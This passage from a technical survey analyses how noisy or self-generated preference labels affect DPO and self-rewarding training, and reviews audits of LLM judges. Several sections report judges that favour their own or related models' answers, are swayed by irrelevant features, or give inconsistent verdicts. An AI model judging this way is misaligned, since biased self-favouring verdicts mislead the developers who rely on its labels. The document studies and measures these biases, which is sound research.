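The first verifier classifies 73% of answers correctly, and only 5% of its pairs are reversals, but fewer than half of its pairs place a right answer above a wrong one. Most of the others contain two wrong answers, because wrong answers are common and a single false pass is enough to make one of them the chosen response. Cutting the false-pass rate from 30% to 10% halves the number of these pairs. Passing every right answer removes the reversals but leaves the number of wrong-against-wrong pairs almost unchanged.

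Answers to the same prompt are not independent, because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 60% of the time and the other half never. Its average accuracy is still 30%, but with the first verifier only 30% of the pairs now rank a right answer above a wrong one, and 54% contain two wrong answers, including every pair from the prompts the model never solves. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* states that chosen-response precision therefore cannot exceed the share of prompts with at least one right candidate. A filter can exceed that limit only by dropping prompts.

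### Reversed pairs and the direction of the update

Take one right and one wrong response to a prompt, and let $\Delta$ be the implicit reward of the right one minus that of the wrong one. Let $d$ be the gradient of the right response's log-probability minus the gradient of the wrong one's. The DPO steps for the correctly ordered pair and for its reversal are

$$u_{\text{correct}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,d, \qquad u_{\text{reversed}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,d$$

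At the start of training $\Delta$ is zero and both weights are 0.5, so the step from a reversed pair exactly cancels the step from a correct pair with the same responses. As $\Delta$ changes, the reversed step becomes $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as large as the correct one, because $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z) = e^z$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is 1.65 at $\Delta = 5$, as in the earlier worked pair, and 20 at $\Delta = 30$.

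A reversed pair's weight can rise only from 0.5 to 1. The ratio of its weight to a correct pair's weight grows mainly because correct pairs lose weight as the model learns them, so errors account for more of the remaining update late in training.

Now suppose that reversals strike at random, at rate $r$, and that all pairs share the same $d$. At the start of training the expected update is proportional to

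$$(1-r)\,d - r\,d = (1-2r)\,d$$

Reversing 10% of the pairs shrinks the update to 80% of its size, and reversing 30% shrinks it to 40%, without changing its direction. At 50% the update vanishes. Training then settles where the correct and reversed pairs balance, at $\beta\Delta = \log\frac{1-r}{r}$, and the model assigns the right response a preference of exactly $1-r$. Random errors below 50% therefore weaken the model's preference for the right response but don't reverse it.

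Systematic errors turn the update as well as shrinking it. Describe each update by two numbers, its push towards correctness and its push towards length. In half of the pairs the right answer is the longer one, so the correct update is $(1, 1)$. In the other half it is the shorter one, and the correct update is $(1, -1)$. True labels give an average of $(1, 0)$, and random reversals at 20% give $(0.6, 0)$. A judge with a length bias might reverse none of the first half and 40% of the second, which is also 20% overall. The average update is then $(0.6, 0.4)$. The push towards correctness is the same as with random errors, but the model also learns to write more, and the update has turned by 34 degrees. Collecting more pairs from this judge would not turn it back. (*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* uses the cosine of this angle, under the name gradient fidelity, to diagnose its verifiers.)

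Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared random label flips with flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference, using simulations in which the flips were known. With true labels, the angle between the learned preference and the true one was about 0.15 in both designs. Random flips at rates of 10% to 40% raised DPO's average angle to 0.38, and flips tied to the unrelated feature raised it to 0.59.

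The kind of error to expect depends on the labeller. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats flipped labels concentrated on close comparisons as more realistic than uniformly distributed ones, since annotators disagree most when the difference is small. These errors do limited harm because the two responses are close in quality. A model that scores its own answers can also mislabel clear-cut comparisons, when the flaw that led it to a wrong answer also leads it to score that answer highly.

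### Correcting for a known error rate

If flips are random and developers know their rate $\varepsilon$, they can correct the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, combine the ordinary loss for the order in the data, $\mathcal{L}$, with the loss for the opposite order, $\mathcal{L}'$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

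On average, the subtraction removes what the flipped labels add. Here $\mathcal{L}$ now stands for the loss under the true order, and $\mathcal{L}'$ for the loss under the reversed order. A correct label occurs with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and gives the expression above, while a flipped label swaps $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{L}'$. In the expected value, the $\mathcal{L}'$ terms cancel and the coefficient of $\mathcal{L}$ is $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which equals 1. In the worked pair, the loss was 0.47 for the true order and 0.97 for the reversed order. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.14 for a flipped one, and their weighted average is again 0.47.

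Conservative DPO, an older heuristic, adds the loss on the given label, weighted by $1-\varepsilon$, to the loss on the flipped label, weighted by $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the assumed probability that a label is wrong. This discourages overconfidence, but averaging the combined loss over the label noise does not recover the loss on clean labels.

Robust DPO needs more data as the noise grows. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to

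$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

for $k$ policy parameters and $n$ pairs. At 30% flips the first factor is 2.5, so keeping the same bound takes about six times as many pairs. The proof covers log-linear policies, which are much simpler than a full language model, and assumes that the reference policy covers the relevant responses well.

For self-made labels, the harder condition to meet is knowing $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in the theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. If the same judge produces the training and validation labels, cross-validation cannot expose its consistent errors. An oracle could measure the rate on a sample, but an average rate doesn't identify which pairs are wrong. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, robust DPO reduced the overall estimation error but left the same angle as DPO, 0.38 for random flips and 0.59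 for feature-dependent ones, so it corrected the strength of the learned preference but not its direction. It also cannot help when both answers in a pair are wrong, because neither order favours a correct answer.

### Correcting one pair at a time

Other methods estimate which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair a probability that its label is flipped. The pair's update falls to zero when that probability is 50% and reverses above that. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a third possibility, that the two responses are tied and the pair should not push the model toward either one.

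PLC-DPO takes its evidence from the model in training. For each pair it computes the margin $m$, which is $\beta$ times the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. It then standardises $m$ against a running mean and standard deviation to get $z$. The weights on the three possibilities are proportional to

$$a_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad a_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad a_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

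where the $a$ values are starting weights and the $\tau$ values set how quickly the evidence counts. A pair with a margin far above average counts mostly as clean, and one far below average counts mostly as flipped. The clean weight multiplies the ordinary DPO loss, the flip weight multiplies the loss for the opposite order, and the tie weight multiplies a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Every margin is zero when training starts, so the method runs plain DPO for a warm-up period and then phases in the corrections on which its weights are most decisive.

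Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, responses from PLC-DPO beat those from DPO trained on the same data 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. On two comparatively clean datasets, PLC-DPO performed about as well as DPO. When Cho and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in one of these datasets, its win rate over DPO rose from 50.0% to 72.3%. The flip option matters most. Removing it lowered the average win rate in one set of tests from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie option lowered it only to 57.6%. Ties can still matter when there are many of them. When exact ties made up 30% of the training pairs, PLC-DPO beat DPO 68.5% of the time.

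The method has no outside source of truth, so it treats a label as flipped when it conflicts with what the model has learnt from the other labels. This makes sense if errors are scattered. But if the model tends to write 17:15 and its judge tends to approve it, the false labels are consistent with one another and the method treats them as clean. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the policy and the reference share systematic errors.

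Luo and colleagues, who did not develop PLC-DPO, tested it using its published recipe and evaluation code with a 1.5B Qwen model and about 20,000 pairs. They compared it with their own method, RW-DPO, which keeps a pair at full weight unless the model clearly contradicts its label. The figures below are win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, scored by a separate reward model.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
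|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO, given the true rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovered only part of the loss, even though the flips were random and it was given the exact flip rate. PLC-DPO held its win rate, apparently without finding the false labels. Flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of its total correction at the three flip rates, the same as if it had corrected pairs at random. With RW-DPO, they received 26%, 43% and 51%. Cho and colleagues' own checks are more favourable. With a 7B model and 20% flips, the average flip weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. The larger model may produce more informative margins. But both methods also beat DPO when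 no labels were flipped, so some of the benefit probably comes from restraining the updates in general, and a good win rate is weak evidence that a method has repaired its data.

There is also a limit on what a single label per pair can reveal. Let $s$ be the true strength of a preference in log-odds. Luo and colleagues prove that even a method that knows $s$, and starts with even odds on whether the label is flipped, will misjudge it with probability at least

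$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|s|}}$$

That is 27% at a strength of 1 and 5% at a strength of 3. Finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires a strength of order $\log n$. For 20,000 pairs, that is a strength of about 10, or a preference of more than 99.99%.

### When the chosen response loses probability

Even with correct labels, DPO can make right answers less likely, because of the weakness Lambert describes. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of chosen responses while the loss improves. It traces this fall to pairs whose two responses have similar representations inside the model.

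A small invented example shows the mechanism. A language model scores each token by the inner product of the token's vector with the model's current internal state. Suppose "No", "Never" and "Yes" have the vectors $(-2, 1)$, $(-3, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, and probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the state along the difference between their vectors, $(1, 1)$. Each unit of that push lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, and raises that of "Yes" by 3. After half a unit, "No" has fallen to 21% and "Never" to 1%, while "Yes" has risen to 78%. The loss has still improved, because "No" is now 16 times as probable as "Never" instead of 6 times. "Yes" gains because subtracting the vectors largely cancels the denial that "No" and "Never" share, and the remainder happens to point towards "Yes".

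Real models behaved this way when Razin and colleagues trained them on one prompt with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" moved most of its probability from "Yes" to variants such as "yes".

For longer responses the theory yields a similarity score, computed from the model's internal states. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of those states over the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

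$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Similarity of wording, measured by edit distance, did not predict the effect.

The paper's main experiment used on-policy pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge marked which ones were refusals. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the model refuse more, but it cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so bad tie-breaking was not the cause. Training only on pairs of two refusals,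 or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the rate. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate.

This matters for the right-against-right and wrong-against-wrong pairs at the start of the section, which are also pairs of one type. Best-against-worst scoring produces them whenever all the samples for a prompt are right or all are wrong, and they may do harm as well as waste training. Pairs made by revision raise a separate concern because the two versions share most of their text. *DPO-Shift* (2025) links displacement to the semantic similarity of chosen and rejected responses in current datasets. However, edit distance was a poor predictor of displacement, so a small edit that turns a wrong answer into a right one need not cause it. The similarity score would be a better check than the amount of shared wording.

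Displacement is a particular problem in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) collects earlier findings that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such problems are correct. If the correct arrival time, 17:25, loses probability, that probability may move to other times, nearly all of which are wrong.

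*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows why the penalty for leaving the reference policy does not prevent this displacement. The objective behind DPO penalises drift over every possible response, but the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises drift only over the responses in the dataset. Under that weaker objective, the best policy reduces each response in the data to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability, provided some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. With two responses per prompt, such an alternative almost always exists. The result shows that the loss allows displacement, but not how much will occur in a given run.

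Developers can add a supervised term that directly rewards the chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed the decline in its runs, although it did not test the same runs without the term. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a supervised term also prevented the drop, but filtering by similarity raised refusals more. A falling chosen reward does not by itself establish displacement. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the chosen reward under DPO rose and then fell to about +2, while the rejected reward reached −25. Because the chosen reward was positive, the chosen responses were still more probable than under the reference policy.

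### A model rewarded by its own probabilities

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also describes a "squeezing effect" that Ren and Sutherland identified, in which lowering the probability of rejected responses concentrates probability on the tokens that were already most likely. When a model's own probabilities serve as the reward, the only effect of training is this kind of concentration.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study that case. In round $t$ the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, and the current model is also the reference policy. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

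$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta\big) = \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the model's most likely answer to a prompt is wrong:

| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (17:15) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Right (17:25) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
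| Wrong (16:25) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

This process, called sharpening, adds no new answers and never changes the order of the existing ones. According to Fu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed a single round and proposed sharpening as a driver of self-improvement.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy. Suppose the table describes 40% of prompts, and on the other 60% the right answer starts at 0.50, with wrong answers at 0.30 and 0.20. A random sample from the starting model is right 42% of the time, and after three rounds this rises to 60%. Accuracy rises because the model has stopped sampling its less likely answers, not because it has learnt any arithmetic. This helps on prompts where its most likely answer was already right, but makes it get the others wrong. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of prompts on which the most likely answer was right from the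 start. Where a question has several acceptable answers, the same process lets the most common one replace the rest.

Scoring with the implicit reward, as Chen and colleagues do, closes the loop in a slightly different way. If the length penalty is zero and $\beta$ stays fixed, the best policy satisfies

$$\log\pi_t - \log\pi_{t-1} = \log\pi_{t-1} - \log\pi_{t-2} + \text{constant}$$

for each prompt. Every round repeats the previous round's change. If human or outside labels set the first change, the model keeps moving in that direction, whether or not the later steps still help.

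### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Fu and colleagues prove that repeated self-rewarding converges under certain conditions. Their central quantity measures how diffuse the starting model is:

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the most likely response under the round-$t$ model. In the table, $\kappa_0$ would be 2. The first result concerns a single round with $n$ training examples. For some problems, any self-rewarding algorithm will leave the model's top response with a probability of 50% or less on a share of prompts at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. A diffuse model may therefore need more than one round.

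The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it states that with high probability

$$\Pr_x\!\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{b_1+b_2}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad b_1 = 1/\sqrt{c}, \qquad b_2 = \sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. On the right, $b_2$ reflects the influence of the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The contribution of $b_1$ shrinks only with more examples per round.

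The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The best policy for the regularised objective lies in the class of models that training can reach.
- The top response never has a probability below $c$, for any prompt in any round.
- The top response always leads the runner-up by a log-probability of at least $\gamma$.
- $\beta$ is no larger than the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The second and third conditions cover every round up to the last, so they assume part of the stability that the theorem is meant to explain. The second is also hard to meet for long text. If the top response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, and $1/\sqrt{c}$ is 194. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, even without the logarithmic factors, it takes about 15 million examples per round for the bound to drop below 100%. For short answers, where $c$ might be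 0.5, the condition is much easier to meet.

The fourth assumption is hard to interpret because Fu and colleagues use $\beta$ in two ways. Their objective divides the KL penalty by $\beta$, which gives an exponent of $1+\beta$. Their training loss, which fits differences in implicit reward to differences in self-reward, gives $1+1/\beta$. The two exponents are equal when $\beta = 1$, the value in the table. With the loss's convention and 10,000 examples, $\beta$ would be around 0.01 and the exponent about 101. One exact round would then almost complete the sharpening, and later rounds would mostly reduce errors from limited data.

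Fu and colleagues call $y_t^*$ the "optimal" response, but this means only that it is the model's own top response, and the theorem does not depend on whether it is right. In the table, the top response goes from 0.50 to 0.98 and its lead over the runner-up widens every round, as the theorem implies, while the right answer disappears. Fu and colleagues correctly write that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. They also present the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the theorem does not support that, because the effect of a diffuse start fades while a bias that determines the top response becomes permanent.

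The result also applies only when the reward is log-probability. In Yuan and colleagues' method, a written rubric can rank a less likely answer first, so the scores may contain information that the probabilities lack. Some methods regularise the rewards to agree from one round to the next, which may reduce noise, but agreement between rounds is not proof that the answer is right.

### When a verifier breaks the loop

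A verifier breaks the loop if its verdicts favour right answers strongly enough to overcome the model's preference for wrong ones. Start with the simplest form of verified synthetic data, in which developers retrain the model only on answers that pass. Each answer's probability then changes in proportion to its pass rate. With the first verifier in this section, the odds of a right answer grow each round by a factor of

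$$K = \frac{\text{pass rate of right answers}}{\text{pass rate of wrong answers}} = \frac{0.8}{0.3} = 2.67$$

Accuracy rises from 30% to 53%, then to 75% and 89%, as long as the pass rates stay the same. The 53% is the chosen-response precision from the start of the section.

In a self-rewarding loop the verifier also has to work against sharpening. Suppose the reward is the model's log-probability plus the log of the pass rate, with $\beta = 1$. Let $W_t$ be the probability of the leading wrong answer divided by that of the right one. Squaring the probabilities squares $W_t$, and the verifier divides the result by $K$:

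$$W_{t+1} = \frac{W_t^2}{K}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{W_{t+1}}{K} = \left(\frac{W_t}{K}\right)^2$$

Squaring shrinks a number below 1 and enlarges a number above 1, so the right answer becomes more likely if $W_0$ is less than $K$ and less likely if $W_0$ is greater. In the table, $W_0$ was $0.50/0.30$, or 1.67, which is below the $K$ of 2.67. Adding the verifier raises the right answer's probability from 30% to 45%, then 71%, then 94%, whereas sharpening alone reduced it to 2%.

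The relevant $K$ is the one for the specific wrong answer, which an average over all wrong answers can hide. If the verifier passes the answer 17:15 in 60% of checks, $K$ is 1.33 and that wrong answer wins, however reliable the verifier is elsewhere. Self-checking can be weaker still. When Qi and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B check its own puzzle answers, its pass rates gave a ratio of only 1.24, so self-checking would rescue only prompts on which the wrong answer was at most 1.24 times as likely as the right one.

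Researchers often explain self-improvement by a generation-verification gap, meaning that a model checks answers better than it produces them. By this arithmetic, the gap has to exist on the mistakes the model makes most often, which may be the ones its own checks miss most often. If a second verifier made independent errors, the ratios would multiply, so two verifiers with a $K$ of 1.24 would together reach 1.54. A second verifier would not help with mistakes that both miss. If the verifier is the model itself and training updates it every round, $K$ can change between rounds, whereas a program that computes the arrival time would reject 17:15 every time.

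## Audits of judges and of the labels they produce

### Mistakes and biases on pairs with a known answer

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish judgement errors from judgement biases. Errors come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning. A bias is a systematic shift in verdicts with something irrelevant, such as length, a confident tone or a note that 90% of people favour the second response. For example, a judge that prefers an answer of 17:15 to the correct 17:25 could have added the minutes wrongly, which is an error, or favoured the response with the tidier layout, which is a bias. To measure bias, they add one irrelevant feature at a time to pairs that people have already ranked, and count only the pairs that the judge ranked correctly beforehand, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as bias.

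In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) measured both problems on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with objective labels in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters picked the wrong response in 37% to 49% of pairs; random guessing would be wrong in 50%. A larger model then rewrote the rejected responses to add appealing but irrelevant features, such as novelty. The average error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points overall and by 11.1 in mathematics, where the judges were initially most accurate. Part of this rise comes from selection, because Lai and colleagues kept only the features that raised the error rate on JudgeBench itself. Selection does not affect the original error rates. These cover only small models, but many self-scoring experiments use models of about this size.

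### Favour for the judge's own answers

Self-preference bias is hard to measure because a good model should often prefer its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses an oracle to separate earned from unearned credit. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let $L$ be the rate at which it picks itself on those pairs, and $I$ the rate at which it picks itself on the pairs it should lose. The excess of self-picks over deserved wins is

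$$\text{Bias} = (1-a)\,I - a\,(1-L)$$

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. The judge picks it in 48 of those pairs and in 12 of the other 40. That is 60 picks in total, equal to the number of pairs in which its answer is better, so the bias is zero even though 12 verdicts wrongly favoured its own answer. The paper therefore treats $I$, here 12 of 40 or 30%, as the harmful quantity.

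Even $I$ mixes favouritism with incompetence, because a judge that makes the same arithmetic error when judging as when answering would prefer 17:15 whoever had written it. A fair comparison needs a judge of similar skill that wrote neither answer. Both faults reverse the training label, but they need different remedies, since hiding the author's name does not correct the arithmetic.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid the need for an oracle by comparing answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, once in each order. The researchers measure bias as the share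 of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is how often the same judge picks a designated answer both times when comparing two answers by other models.

| Judge | Picked itself in both orders | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
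| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves by a statistically significant margin, nine favoured other models, and three showed no clear bias. So "self-preference" is a poor description of judges in general.

Either answer in an outside pair can be the designated one, so the baseline should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. That implies about 87% consistency for LongCat and about 1% for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama-3.2-3B's score of zero is not evidence of fairness, because its verdicts almost never stayed the same when the order was swapped.

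For the same reason, subtracting the baseline does not remove a general preference for length or style, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. A judge that always picks the longer answer, and also writes the longest answers, would pick its own answer every time against a baseline of 50%. Part of LongCat's +0.307 may be a preference for a style it happens to write in. The "equal" pairs are also only approximately equal, since the two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 on 52% of individual answers. None of the 20 models dates from 2026, so these figures may not describe the newest judges.

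*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without writing style as a cue. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared pool, so there was no prose to recognise. When the judges did not know which model had made a selection, they showed no self-preference, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls for quality and severity. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. The study does not rule out self-preference in ordinary text, where judges can use style as a cue, but the effect of labels is a good reason for developers to keep authorship out of the judge's prompt.

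In a pure self-scoring loop, a bias towards the model's own style can still favour the more typical response, even though the model wrote both. A bias towards its own authorship matters more when the dataset also includes other models' answers, or when the model later helps evaluate the result.

Judges can also favour models related to them. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), one model generates training data for a student model, and a judge related to the generator then evaluates the student. The judge and the generator are the same model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to one model family. Judges favoured their related students across several models and benchmarks. This bias is harder to detect than direct self-preference, perhaps because the judge did not write the answers it favours. A verifier from the learner's own family may therefore be less independent than it seems, even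 if it is a separate model. However, these experiments measure bias during evaluation and do not show how a related judge changes a set of preference pairs.

### Repeated verdicts and what averaging repairs

A judge that samples its output can give different verdicts on the same prompt. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. It measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when runs always match and 0 when they match no more often than by chance. Llama 3.1 scored 0.265, DeepSeek-R1 0.507 and Qwen 3 0.563, all below the usual target of 0.8. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. The same judges were much more consistent on some other tasks, such as rating the coherence of summaries.

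Low consistency limits accuracy. Qwen 3's three runs disagreed on 38.7% of cases. If every case has one right verdict, at least one of the three verdicts in each of those cases is wrong. At least 12.9% of all its verdicts are then wrong, and its accuracy is at most about 87%. This limit doesn't hold if many of the cases are true ties, for which a split verdict is reasonable.

High consistency does not put a floor under accuracy. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 plans for a space mission five times each. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the plans as the judge sees them, was 0.748 for a single score and 0.937 for the average of five. The standard formula for averaging $k$ ratings with single-rating reliability $R$ gives exactly this improvement:

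$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}, \qquad \frac{5 \times 0.748}{1 + 4 \times 0.748} = 0.937$$

Averaging three ratings, as Yuan and colleagues do, would give a reliability of 0.90. The formula does not use the correct score, so a judge that always added a point for length would be just as reliable.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, found that judges can be consistent but biased. Nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single rating, and the other three needed two, yet the audit describes them as "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". Between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeats came from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Lowering it made judges more consistent but hardly changed their average severity. Constant severity cancels within a preference pair, so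 the damage comes from errors that affect one response more than the other.

Small differences in score are the least reliable. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 examples per task. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the gap between strong and weak models, but about as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other. Two responses from one model are often similarly close in score, and their preference label rests on a single example rather than an average over 200.

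### Three responses without a ranking

Judges can also contradict themselves across questions, even when they answer each one consistently. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines one such conflict, in which a judge scores response $x$ higher than $y$ but prefers $y$ in a direct comparison. Which response is labelled as preferred in the dataset then depends on whether the developer asked for scores or a comparison.

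A judge's verdicts can also conflict by forming a cycle. Among the earlier answers to the train question, A has clear working but ends at 17:15, B says only "It arrives at 17:25", and C gives 17:25 with a stray remark about time zones. A judge might prefer A to B because A has clear working, and B to C because both give the same time but C adds the stray remark. Comparing C with A, it might notice that the times differ, redo the sum and prefer C. Each verdict has an understandable reason, but together they rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

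No scores can reproduce this, because they would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. In the Bradley-Terry model the differences around the cycle must add up to zero:

$$[r(A)-r(B)] + [r(B)-r(C)] + [r(C)-r(A)] = 0$$

If the judge made each of its three choices with probability 73%, each difference in reward would have to be 1 and the sum would be 3. If all three pairs are in the data with equal weight, the DPO loss is lowest when the three implicit rewards are equal. They are already equal at the start of training, so the updates cancel and the model learns nothing from the cycle.

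An incomplete cycle does more harm. If the dataset contains only (A, B) and (B, C), DPO can fit both pairs, which ranks A above C. In this example, the judge would have correctly preferred C to A. Scoring each response separately prevents cycles because numbers always have an order, but it does not resolve the conflict between the criteria.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures such conflicts by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change to give a valid ranking, with ties allowed. It separately measures how far verdicts fail to reverse when the two responses swap places. Neither measure needs human labels. In the train example the count is one, but reversing any of the three verdicts would give a valid ranking. Reversing C against A puts A on top, reversing A against B puts B on top, and reversing B against C puts C on top, so the count can't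 be used to tell which verdict is wrong.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo, used as the judge, produced inconsistent rankings in all four scenarios, and generally did so more often when the competing models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent, to roughly the same degree whether the models were close or far apart. The paper suggests that this weaker judge could not distinguish the quality of the outputs. On-policy pairs are exposed to inconsistent judging because both responses come from one model. Better instructions may not help much. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

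Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having biased judges pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority. But taking the majority can create cycles even when each criterion ranks the responses consistently. If three criteria rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

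### Earlier scores left in the prompt

Revision loops call a judge several times on versions of the same text. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier score affects the next one. Eight models gave 20 fixed texts scores out of five, with 4.0 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

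Across 185,271 valid responses, seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the extra information. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The size of the prior score sometimes hardly mattered. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 assigned a score of 5 a probability of 93% without the extra information and almost 0% with it, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. Because the prompt changed in several ways at once, the drop cannot be attributed to the prior score alone. The many repeats make the estimates precise for these 20 texts, but not for texts in general.

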